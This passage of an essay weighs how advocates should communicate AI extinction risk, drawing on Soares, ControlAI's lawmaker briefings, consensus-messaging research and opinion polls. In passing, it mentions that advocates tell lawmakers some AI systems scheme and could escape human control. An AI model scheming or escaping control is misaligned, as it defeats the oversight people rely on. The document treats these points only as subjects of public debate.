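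Participants' favourite on all three measures was the start of a blog series by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher. He argues that AI systems can behave in qualitatively new ways as they grow, and the posts barely mention existential risk. Participants least liked a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who argues explicitly that AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe. They said they wanted empirical evidence and pieces written by AI researchers, and complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear or existential risk.

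The pilot didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed, so this result doesn't show that weaker claims persuade more. People tend to agree with a text that is close to what they already think, and such a text gives them little reason to change their minds. A participant could have disliked Carlsmith's talk and enjoyed Steinhardt's posts, yet raised their p(doom) only after the talk. In Gates's interviews, finding the arguments valid didn't predict a lasting effect either.

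The readings also differed in much more than the strength of their claims. Steinhardt writes as a colleague about technical matters, while Carlsmith presents a long philosophical argument. If Steinhardt had made Carlsmith's argument and supported it with experiments, participants might have rated it highly. Everyone read the same eight items in the same order, so the earlier ones could have affected the ratings of the later ones. According to social judgment theory, specialists should reject more positions than newcomers do, which would make these 28 people a poor guide to the general public.

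One reader of the study raised the most important objection to gentle introductions, that they might bring researchers into the field to work on problems that have little to do with existential risk. A researcher who learns from Steinhardt that large systems behave unpredictably could reasonably decide to study ordinary reliability. That would be a success to someone who thinks better reliability is the most useful thing a newcomer could work on.

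Opinion has also moved since 2022. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that people outside the AI companies increasingly hear the warnings as a safety alarm rather than a thought experiment about probabilities. A strong claim is probably closer now to what many listeners already believe, which reduces any advantage a weaker claim had.

### The case for stating the full claim

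Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks weaker claims do more harm than good. In MIRI's 2025 *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argues that listeners pick up on how a speaker feels about her message. They will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if she acts ashamed of it, and are more likely to take the threat seriously if she treats it as obvious and serious.

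He describes a dinner with an elected official where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest claim was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that a much bigger worry was that a superintelligence could wipe out humanity, starting in as little as three years. The guests had made a much weaker claim than the official already believed.

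Some evidence suggests that a speaker's confidence matters. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how people influence each other, describes experiments in which people stated an opinion and how confident they were in it. Whether they compromised or adopted the other person's view depended on the difference in confidence, and hardly at all on how far apart the opinions were. But a speaker can be confident about a modest claim too. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the essay *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* similarly writes that not seeming ashamed is mostly a special case of being personally confident.

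Soares's second argument is that people notice when a request doesn't fit the danger. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that would, roughly, have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. A friend of his who helped write the bill concluded that Soares's advice was wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a milder one might have become law.

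Soares drew the opposite lesson. Senator Ted Cruz had said that regulation would put the United States behind China, and J. D. Vance had said that it would entrench the largest companies. Soares thought these remarks showed that politicians saw the issue as regulating an ordinary industry. He writes that anyone who really believed everybody was going to die would hardly ask for annual reports, so the request looks "fishy".

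People who make a modest request may still be very worried, though. People terrified of fires also ask for smoke detectors, and legislators often begin with the only measure that can pass. Soares accepts that the history of SB 1047 doesn't favour either interpretation, since he and his friend each saw in it what they already believed.

Soares relies more on the reception of his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five gave strong praise. This is weak evidence that blunt claims persuade people. Someone can recommend a book as important without accepting its conclusion, and most of the elected officials and people working in AI they approached declined to comment. Soares doesn't compare the book's reception with that of a milder one, and his essay ends by asking readers to order the book. The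 endorsements do show that respected people can publicly praise a blunt statement of the danger, which some of his colleagues had doubted. They surprised his friend, who still wasn't sure that a bolder SB 1047 would have done better in earlier years.

Soares's objection is strongest against one common understatement, the argument that AI deserves attention even if the chance of disaster is tiny. In a discussion of his essay, he said that people who retreat to this argument do a lot of damage. Listeners have good reason to associate a tiny probability and enormous stakes with Pascal's mugging. A speaker who believes the risk is 30% but says "even if it's only one in a million" replaces a claim her listener might dispute with one that sounds like a trick.

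### Telling lawmakers about extinction

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes the nonprofit ControlAI's direct approach to politicians. Between late 2024 and May 2025, she met more than 70 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies. Some 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for simple tasks. One in three of those she met publicly backed a campaign statement that acknowledged the concern about extinction and called for regulation of the most advanced systems, though people had told ControlAI at the outset that no lawmaker would support such strong wording.

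About 23 of the 70 lawmakers signed, which refutes the prediction that none would. But this doesn't show that the strong claim persuaded more of them than a weak one would have, because ControlAI had no comparison group that heard about accidents or fraud instead. The lawmakers had also agreed to a meeting about AI risk, so they were probably more open to the subject than their colleagues. And signing meant acknowledging a concern about extinction, not saying that extinction is likely, so a politician who put the chance at 2% could sign in good conscience.

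García Martínez also avoids opening with the bare claim. She found that people tend to respond to "AI poses an extinction risk" with "How so?", and that as a policy adviser she lacked the authority to answer convincingly on her own. So she first shows the CAIS statement and its signatories (see the section on expert opinion), which gives her a larger *k* in the formula. She then explains how companies train AI systems before mentioning that some of these systems scheme. Her method combines a strong claim with the small steps Yudkowsky recommends, so its success isn't evidence for relying on either alone.

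Stating the whole claim also brought out objections that a milder one would have left hidden. One parliamentarian told her that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks, so she could ask whether boards always work perfectly. If she had talked only about the need for safety reports, the lawmaker might have nodded and kept believing that boards would handle the problem.

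The campaign has grown since. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* counts over 200 parliamentarians briefed and more than 110 UK lawmakers in its coalition, and the group also lobbies the US Congress. A later analysis found that about 48.5% of the politicians who met ControlAI went on to support it, excluding those who had signed without a meeting. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* compares the campaign's recruitment rate with that of other campaigns, accounting for each one's staff and starting advantages. García Martínez says she followed up relentlessly with politicians who didn't answer, so even a favourable comparison couldn't separate the effect of the message from the effect of her persistence.

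### When starting small is honest

All teachers leave things out, and people don't consider a physics teacher dishonest for starting with Newton's laws, even though she knows they fail at very high speeds. García Martínez similarly explains training before scheming. Her listeners hear the claim about extinction in the same meeting, and the earlier steps help them judge it.

The order of a speaker's claims doesn't change what an ideal reasoner ends up believing, provided that the reasoner hears all of them. In the earlier model of trust, suppose a listener trusts a speaker at 0.8, and the speaker makes one ordinary claim (*p* = 0.5) and one unrelated strange claim (*p* = 0.01), with *a* = 0.1 for both. If the strange claim comes first, trust drops to 0.29 and then recovers to 0.67. If the ordinary claim comes first, trust rises to 0.95 and then falls to 0.67. Belief in the strange claim also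 ends at 0.67 either way. Starting with the ordinary claim still helps with real people, who may stop listening when their trust is at 0.29.

Understatement becomes concealment when the speaker wants the listener to mistake it for the speaker's real view. The philosopher Paul Grice pointed out that people in conversation expect each other to give as much information as the occasion requires. If a doctor suspects cancer but tells her patient only that the lump "may need a small operation," she has said nothing false, but he will reasonably conclude that it isn't serious. Similarly, if a lawmaker asks a campaigner what worries her about AI and she mentions only accidents, the lawmaker will assume she expects nothing worse.

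If he later finds out what she really thinks, he has to revise his opinion of her honesty as well as of AI. The formula gives a rough idea of how much influence she could lose. A less credible speaker (*k* = 30) could in principle persuade a listener through a series of claims, each 30 points beyond his current position. He would move 11 points each time, or 33 after three claims, compared with 6 for a single claim 80 points away. But if he discovers her real view after the first claim and her *k* falls to 15, the next claim moves him only 4 points, and he may take back the first 11. He is quite likely to find out, because many people who warn about AI have published their views, and a lawmaker's staff can look them up.

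One test of whether a weaker claim is misleading is whether the speaker would mind the listener reading everything she has written on the subject. Another is how she answers if he asks whether the outcome she described is the worst she expects. García Martínez advises advocates to convey sincerely what they believe, and says that someone who thinks humanity faces extinction helps nobody by hiding it. A speaker with only a few minutes can mention that she thinks AI could cause human extinction, then spend the rest of the time on a smaller point that the listener can check. She loses some trust by mentioning extinction, but she avoids losing more later if the listener discovers that she hid her view.

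Saying less than one believes doesn't always mislead people. Readers know that joint statements such as the 2026 employees' letter are compromises, so they don't expect each signatory's full opinion. A bill has to specify what companies must do, and doesn't need to record its authors' fears. But an author who testifies in favour of the bill could mislead legislators by understating her fears, because they may ask her why she wants it.

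Honesty also limits how strong a claim can be. Soares advises people to say what they actually believe, and he believes that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone. A researcher who puts the risk at 10% but repeats the title of his book to sound courageous would mislead her audience too. Her full claim is that there is about a 10% chance of catastrophe and that she doesn't know how to reduce it much.

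## Whether expert opinion and other indirect arguments persuade newcomers

Before making her own argument, a speaker can say who else is worried, as García Martínez does when she shows lawmakers the CAIS statement. A listener doesn't need to know how AI systems are trained to understand that many researchers and company heads have signed a sentence about extinction. The list of signatories also counters the suspicion that only cranks believe such things. It may even persuade people who share Scott Alexander's distrust of clever arguments, since he still trusts archaeology professors on ancient history.

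In the earlier model of trust, a newcomer who gave a claim a 1% chance lowered her trust in the speaker from 0.80 to 0.29 on hearing it. If a list of eminent signatories first raises her estimate to 10%, hearing the claim leaves her trust at 0.80 and raises her belief in the claim to 82%. This overstates the benefit if the speaker got the opinion from the same experts, because the speaker's word then adds nothing to theirs. Also, someone who believes a claim only because experts do has no answer when she meets an expert who rejects it.

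### Evidence from climate change and vaccines

Most research on this kind of argument is about climate change. Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed the *gateway belief model*, in which people's estimate of how far scientists agree influences their other opinions on the subject. According to the model, people who are told that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening raise their estimate of the consensus. They then become slightly more convinced that the climate is changing and that humans are the cause, and more worried about it. Those changes make them more willing to support public action. *The Gateway Belief Model* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, 2019) tested this sequence on 6,301 Americans and found the predicted changes.

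Two larger bodies of evidence show how much of the effect survives each step. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* combines 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) covers 10,527 people. Effects are in standard deviations:

| What researchers measured | 43 experiments | 27 countries |
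|---|---|---|
| What people think scientists believe | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| What people believe themselves | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Worry | – | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | – | No direct effect |

People who are told about the scientific consensus on climate change readily raise their estimates of it, but their own beliefs change only about a fifth as much, or less. This may be partly because many of them already believed in climate change and couldn't become much more convinced. The average participant in the 27 countries also underestimated the consensus by only 12 percentage points.

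Some findings are encouraging for the use of expert opinion to persuade newcomers to AI risk. In the 27-country test, the message corrected people's idea of the consensus more when they hadn't seen it before. It also worked better on people who distrusted climate scientists, whose idea of the consensus was less accurate to begin with. *The Gateway Belief Model* (2025), a replication in China, found that people who felt less affected by global warming were more likely to adjust their idea of the consensus. Nobody has personal experience of extinction, so newcomers may rely on experts in the same way. But a stronger message did not increase worry in the 27-country test, where participants who also read that 88% of experts consider climate change a crisis were no more worried than those who read only the 97% figure.

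Researchers disagree about whether any of this changes support for policy. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025), which van der Linden co-wrote, combines nine studies with 12,975 people. It concludes that consensus messages do increase support for public action, by way of the beliefs and worry in the middle of the model. This needn't contradict the 27-country test. Suppose that a message raises perceived consensus by 0.5 standard deviations, that each standard deviation of perceived consensus adds 0.2 to belief, and that each standard deviation of belief adds 0.3 to support (all invented numbers). The effect on support is then

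0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03 standard deviations

A researcher who simply compared people who had seen the message with people who hadn't would need about 17,000 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that effect.

The multiplication gives the right answer only if its later factors are right, though. Researchers randomly assign who sees the message, but not what people come to believe. Someone who thinks scientists agree may support climate policy because of her politics or the newspaper she reads, in which case the product overstates the message's effect. This seems to have happened in *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, a set of studies run in December 2021. People who thought experts agreed about vaccines supported vaccination more, but the researchers found no evidence that this belief caused their support.

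The best result for consensus messages also comes from a study of vaccination behavior. Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, surveyed Czech doctors and found that 90% trusted the vaccines, while the public most often guessed 50%. They told a random part of a public sample the true figure and followed everyone for nine months. Those who were told were more likely to get vaccinated, and the difference lasted. The correction was large because people had badly misjudged a profession they knew and mostly trusted, and they could act on it at the nearest clinic.

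Critics also object that people who have just read "97%" may only be repeating it from memory when asked how many scientists agree, which would look like a large effect on perceived consensus. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* argues that consensus messages do correct misperceptions. Rode et al. (2022) describe a 2019 study by Ma and colleagues in which a consensus message made Republican and independent climate sceptics feel pushed, which reduced their support for policy. Van der Linden's team replied that such messages don't cause this reaction, known as reactance. Dan Kahan, a law professor, questions whether laboratory results carry over to a world where people hear competing messages and interpret them to suit their side. Landrum and Slater, in *Open Questions in Scientific Consensus Messaging Research*, observe that researchers also disagree about how to study the question.

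### Consensus messages about AI

The closest experiments on AI, however, suggest that people do listen to experts, at least about AI's benefits. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which people read that scientists agree about beneficial uses of AI. Readers then perceived more agreement among scientists, which made them more favourable and hopeful, and in turn more supportive of AI research. No one appears to have run the same experiment with experts' agreement about extinction.

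AI scientists may also be weaker messengers than climate scientists. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) compared Americans' views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. People viewed AI scientists most negatively, mainly because they believed AI scientists' work was causing unintended consequences. This belief may not weaken a warning much, because someone who thinks AI scientists are reckless already partly agrees with one who says the field is dangerous. Opinions of AI scientists also depended much less on politics, so a consensus message about AI might meet less partisan resistance than one about the climate.

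A speaker who cites scientists also tells the listener something about the scientists. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024) makes this point about the climate message, using a representative survey of 2,545 people. The point fits the earlier model of trust. A newcomer who finds extinction absurd may conclude from the CAIS statement that AI researchers are stranger than she had thought.

### The AI Impacts poll

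The only direct comparison of expert opinion with object-level arguments about AI risk comes from a 2024 poll that Katja Grace ran with Nathan Young. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the poll as "small and scrappy", without careful analysis or error checking. Grace and Young questioned about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

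In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. That is far less than the 6 or 7 points that followed an hour's discussion or a video, but these people read only a few lines. The rise may also be due to chance. If about 100 people raised their estimate and 75 lowered it, and each was equally likely to do either, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time.

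The eleven arguments ranked roughly like this by their effect on estimates:

| Place | What the argument claimed |
|---|---|
| Top | AI gives some people the power to impose a future that others would find catastrophic; AI speeds up and spreads other dangerous technologies; events move too fast for people to control |
| Middle | AI will be like a superior second species; capable systems will pursue goals that clash with ours; people will hand most decisions to AI |
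| Near the bottom | Developers don't understand how their systems work inside; AI will have very large impacts; AI will intensify harmful competition; AI will contribute to music |
| Last | Experts give extinction or disempowerment a substantial probability |

The most effective arguments were about ordinary human processes getting out of control rather than machines with their own aims. In the 2026 Quinnipiac poll, too, more Americans worried about people misusing AI than about autonomous agents. But each argument had only about 45 readers, so 20% going up and 15% going down means nine people against seven, and a few different answers could reorder the whole table.

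Grace and Young included the argument about music as a control. They introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third from last at raising estimates of the risk and third from the top for being compelling. Grace took this as a reason to doubt that the public can tell an argument from random noise. But participants may have correctly judged that the text makes a good case that AI will produce music. In that case, the ratings would be weak evidence of whether anyone found the danger convincing. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut his estimate from 26% to zero.

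People changed their estimates more often when they answered with a slider than with buttons, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot on a slider twice. Their initial estimates were lower with buttons, and Young suspects that seeing options for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers look more acceptable.

In the first round, each argument had counterarguments listed beneath it, and 21 of 40 people lowered their estimates, while 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 1% of the time. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. The rounds took place at different times with different people, so this isn't a proper experiment, but the change is large.

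It is odd that people ended up *lower* than they began, since an objection might be expected only to cancel the argument. They may have assumed that those who fear extinction have an overwhelming case. If they then see a four-line case followed by a plausible objection, they learn that the case is weaker than they thought, and by the earlier arithmetic an unconvincing argument is evidence against its conclusion. The objections also came last. One reader suggested following each objection with a reply, which might restore the argument's effect or reverse the result again.

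### What the experts' number did

Grace was surprised that the argument from expert opinion failed, because it is the one people use most often in public. It most likely failed because it told most participants that experts were less worried than they were. A commenter on the poll quotes the text as saying that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction, while participants' own estimates started at an average of 24% and a median of 11%.

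*Anchoring* is the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People guessed 25% on average after the wheel stopped at 10, and 45% after it stopped at 65. An expert's estimate is relevant, though, so a sensible person with no special knowledge should move towards it. The poll can't distinguish anchoring from deference to experts, because both predict that people will move towards the expert's estimate.

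Suppose that everyone moves a fifth of the way from her own estimate to 5%. Someone who starts at 1% rises to 1.8%, and someone who starts at 24% falls to about 20%. The average changes by

0.2 × (5 − 24) = −3.8 points

On this account, a quoted figure raises the average only if it is higher than the listeners' own average, which is a demanding condition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as predicting a 10–25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe. The middle of that range would still have lowered the average in this poll, though it would have raised the median participant's estimate.

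A lower estimate also may not mean less worry. If people use such percentages loosely, as the earlier surveys suggest, someone who learns that worried experts say 5% may lower her own number while feeling as worried as before. But if participants took "5%" as reassurance, the text was in effect an argument against worrying. One reader of the same list of arguments told AI Impacts that a 5% risk supports the claim that catastrophe is possible, but not that it is likely.

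Anyone could test the explanation with the raw data, which Grace and Young published. If the explanation is right, people who started below 5% should have raised their estimates after reading about the experts, and people who started above it should have lowered them. If both groups lowered their estimates, the number isn't the full explanation. The version in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives a range of "0.4% to 5%", which would presumably be even less persuasive.

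Bad writing may have contributed. *The Best Lay Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay* argues that some of the polled texts were too compressed for laypeople. Its example is a sentence about developers "repeatedly modifying random systems", in which most people would understand each word but not the whole. The author offers clearer versions but didn't test them. The text about experts was easier to follow, but it didn't name any of them or explain why they were worried. A newcomer might respond differently to Geoffrey Hinton explaining why he left Google.

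Field's survey of AI experts offers at most weak evidence that an expert's argument may persuade people more than a report of expert opinion. His participants rated the text by Stuart Russell, an eminent colleague, more favourably than the others, but the differences between texts weren't significant. The participants also weren't newcomers, and Russell's text contained an argument, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of his standing.

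### When experts disagree in public

The message that 97% of climate scientists agree on human-caused warming works because 97% is close to everyone. AI experts are much more divided. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 99%, while *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* lists Yann LeCun as believing it is effectively zero. A newcomer may reasonably want to know why they disagree before she supports anything as drastic as halting AI development. If an argument failed to convince LeCun, who understands the technology far better than she does, she may suspect it has a flaw she can't see.

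A speaker can choose among several true summaries of this disagreement. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance that AI's long-run outcome would be extremely bad, "e.g., human extinction", and 62% gave a lower chance. *An International Agreement* goes further and claims a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat. In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both. A speaker could truthfully say that most AI experts in Field's survey take the subject seriously. If she says that they expect a catastrophe, a listener can easily find experts who disagree, such as LeCun, and will trust her less.

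Experts appear calmer than the public when surveys ask about AI in general. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Pew Research Center found that 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) also finds that experts see lower risks than the public does. When Ananya Karanam and her colleagues at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most, the answers differed greatly from the headlines about existential threats. Experts who give these answers may still worry about extinction. A researcher who gives AI a 90% chance of being wonderful and a 10% chance of killing everyone would tell Pew that she expects a positive effect, and might tell Karanam that she worries most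 about misinformation, because it is already here. But a newcomer who asks what experts think about AI, and gets an honest answer, may well end up less worried.

Disagreement among experts still gives a newcomer a reason not to dismiss the danger. Yoshua Bengio said in 2023 that he saw a 20% chance of catastrophe, while LeCun puts it near zero. If she can't tell who is right and gives them equal weight, her estimate is 10%. To get below 1%, she would have to be more than 95% sure that LeCun was right. But her estimate depends on which experts were picked. With Yampolskiy in Bengio's place, equal weights would give about 50%, and a sceptic could lower the figure by adding three more people who agree with LeCun. She would do better to use a survey whose respondents weren't chosen to make a point.

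A televised debate may lead newcomers to underestimate how much experts agree, even when they have seen an accurate count of expert opinion. In 2016 the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how many experts on a panel took each side of various questions. Some also read one comment from an expert on each side. Those who read the comments saw less agreement among the experts and were worse at telling questions with a strong consensus from questions without one, although they had the same counts in front of them. A programme that invites one researcher who is worried about AI and one who isn't probably makes the field look evenly divided, whatever the true proportions.

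### Admissions and neglected warnings

Some advocates quote the companies instead of the scientists. Besides Amodei's 10–25%, *An International Agreement* cites Sam Altman of OpenAI, who called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and Elon Musk of xAI, who called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation. Newcomers can easily see why these warnings are striking, because companies usually have a reason to play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco companies did.

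Sceptics suspect company heads of advertising how powerful their products are, but the dates weaken that suspicion for two of the three. Altman wrote his sentence in early 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, and Musk made his remark in 2017, six years before he founded xAI. The dates also weaken the advocates' case, because neither statement was an admission about the company now being blamed. A newcomer may also ask why anyone who believed AI was so dangerous would build it. Company heads usually answer that others would build it less carefully. That answer could be sincere or merely convenient, so their later conduct is poor evidence of what they believe. No experiment seems to have tested whether quoting them persuades anyone.

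Another indirect argument is that people have ignored true warnings before. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good reply to someone who says extinction from AI can't be a serious possibility because a great scientist rejects it. It can't show that the danger is real, because great scientists have also rejected a vast number of ideas that were wrong, and those cases are rarely retold.

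A listener can't learn anything about AI from past warnings without knowing how many of the ignored ones were false. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner attempted a similar count for the European Environment Agency in 2013. They examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms about health or the environment, and judged that only four clearly were. Many of the others were real risks, and some remained undecided. But most of these alarms concerned particular chemicals, foods and diseases, and had some evidence behind them from the start, so the count is unlikely to persuade a listener who groups AI risk with doomsday prophecies.

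## Starting from familiar harms, recent events and shared values

A campaigner can also start with something the listener already worries about. A parent who has never heard of p(doom) may be uneasy about how long her son spends talking to a chatbot, and an accountant may wonder whether he will still have a job in five years. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend this approach and hope the resulting public pressure will produce rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

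These approaches rely on two findings from psychology. The *availability heuristic*, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1973, is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Many people who followed the news in August 2025 can recall Adam Raine, a Californian 16-year-old whose family sued OpenAI after his suicide, but nobody can recall a human extinction. The *self-reference effect* is the tendency to remember information better when it relates to oneself. In a typical experiment, people remember more words from a list if they had to decide whether each word describes them.

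Remembering a word is very different from signing a petition, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that these effects occur with messages about AI. They also credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with changing opinion and policy, which they have to reconcile with their argument. They explain its influence by pointing out that viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and that millions had lived through the Second World War. But the film also showed something no viewer had experienced, so a good film about AI might change opinion and policy too.

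Relying on availability is awkward because it is a bias. Trippenbach and colleagues grant that Raine's case may lead people to think such deaths are more common than they are. A campaigner who benefits from that mistake has little standing to object when someone decides that AI is safe because her own chatbot has always been helpful.

### What the message test measured

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 American adults to find out which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Three messages dealt with each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

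This method is called *maximum difference scaling*. A message scores above zero if people choose it as the most persuasive more often than as the least persuasive, and zero if they choose it equally often for both. Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and those about children also scored very well. Messages about weapons scored modestly. People chose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk more often as the least persuasive than as the most, and existential risk scored lowest.

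The abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". In the detailed results, however, it came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

The paper shows the scores in charts and mainly discusses their order. Even with exact scores, a campaigner couldn't work out how many more people would act, because the method compares messages only with each other. Suppose a message about jobs would get 33% of people to sign a petition, and one about extinction 30% (invented numbers). If everyone could sense that small difference, they would all choose the jobs message, and the extinction message would look hopeless. Some theme must also come last, even if all six are persuasive.

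Each message appeared about 3.3 times per respondent (15 × 4/18), or roughly 3,500 times in all, so chance differences in who answered probably matter little to the overall ranking. The choice of messages matters more, because there were only three per theme. One of the mental health messages, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," scored low enough to pull the theme below zero, while the other two averaged about zero. If one clumsy sentence can lower a theme's score that much, the wording of three sentences could also explain part of existential risk's last place. Three messages per theme are therefore weak support for Trippenbach and colleagues' conclusion that the theme matters more than the way a message presents it.

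The test also didn't measure belief. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is quite likely may still doubt that a petition would prevent it, and so reasonably choose the message about children. Nobody signed anything, either. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So jobs, the theme that won the test, may be a poor choice for getting people to write to a legislator. Children may be a safer choice, since the three messages about them had the most similar scores and appealed to both parties.

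Seismic was already arguing for a focus on everyday harms before the test, though the test's forced-choice questions gave respondents little room to answer out of politeness. A better test would show each person one message or none, then count how many sign a real petition.

### Whether one worry crowds out another

Critics have also often complained that the extinction message distracts people from harms AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim between February and June 2024 in the three news-headline experiments described earlier.

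Participants in the treatment groups read five headlines with short introductions, while the control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and introductions in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content. On a scale from 1 to 5, headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These increases are 6 or 7% of the scale's length, about the same share as the effect of Scott Alexander's essays on answers to a different question.

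If the headlines distracted people, ratings of immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses should have fallen:

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing them | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI is capable of causing them | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| They are likely within ten years | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact would be significant | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

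Only the 0.18 change was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses (they had registered 69). The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed significance and didn't recur in June with a larger sample. It is the only result that fits the claim that the headlines distract people from immediate harms. The post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* welcomes the study, but the table only slightly supports the idea that the worries strengthen each other. Mostly, the headlines had no reliable effect on concern about immediate harms.

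It is harder for a parliament to legislate on two problems at once than for a person to worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction takes funding and regulators' attention away from present harms. The experiments' five headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of coverage.

### Whether concern about jobs carries over

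Trippenbach and colleagues' strategy depends on concern about present harms leading people to worry about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read only about immediate harms, but their article focuses on whether talk of existential risk distracts from those harms and doesn't discuss whether this group became more worried about extinction. The data are public, so someone could check.

Polls only hint at whether one worry about AI leads to another. In September 2026, CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. That could mean that one worry leads to another, or that some people distrust AI in general. But worries about jobs and extinction can also move in opposite directions. In 2025, YouGov found that the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race had risen since March, while the share who expected it to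 reduce the number of jobs in their own industry had fallen. Hoes and Gilardi also treat existential and immediate risks as distinct concerns in their statistical analysis, rather than as degrees of the same concern.

It probably matters what sort of job loss the listener has in mind. Suppose she thinks AI could cause extinction only if it came to surpass people at nearly all work, gives that a 10% chance, and gives extinction a 5% chance if it happens. Her overall estimate is

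0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%

If news about automation raises the first number to 60%, her estimate rises to 3%. But worrying that her employer will use a mediocre chatbot as an excuse to cut staff doesn't change the first number. A parent's fear that a chatbot will encourage her son to harm himself doesn't raise it either, though it may convince her of another step in the argument, that companies release products they can't control.

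Trippenbach and colleagues don't need public worry about current harms to extend to existential risk, because they are counting on the resulting laws to cover both. Outrage over suicides could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protections, all of which would also apply to more dangerous systems. They compare this to how separate complaints about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into environmental policy. They also warn that legislators might settle for age limits on chatbots, which would calm parents but do nothing about systems that escape human control.

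### The charge of bait and switch

A campaign that recruits parents to protect children and then uses their support to work on preventing extinction invites accusations of *bait and switch* (advertising one thing and selling another). Such accusations are serious for a movement whose message many people already find suspicious.

One reply is that the two causes overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make existential risks worse. For example, a society that can't agree on basic facts may handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis badly. The paper proposes ways this could happen but doesn't estimate how likely they are, so it shows that the overlap is possible but not that it is large. It is also mostly about other catastrophes rather than AI systems escaping control.

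The other reply is that the parent asked for an independent audit, whatever else it achieves. That works as long as the campaign asks for things she wants. She might be dismayed to learn that the campaign is using her name to support a halt to AI research that she hopes will cure her son's diabetes. The earlier test of honesty, whether the campaigner would mind the parent reading the strategy paper, applies here too. Trippenbach and colleagues published theirs, but few parents read preprints, so a campaigner should tell them about the larger aim herself, which needn't take more than a sentence.

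### Arguing from the listener's values

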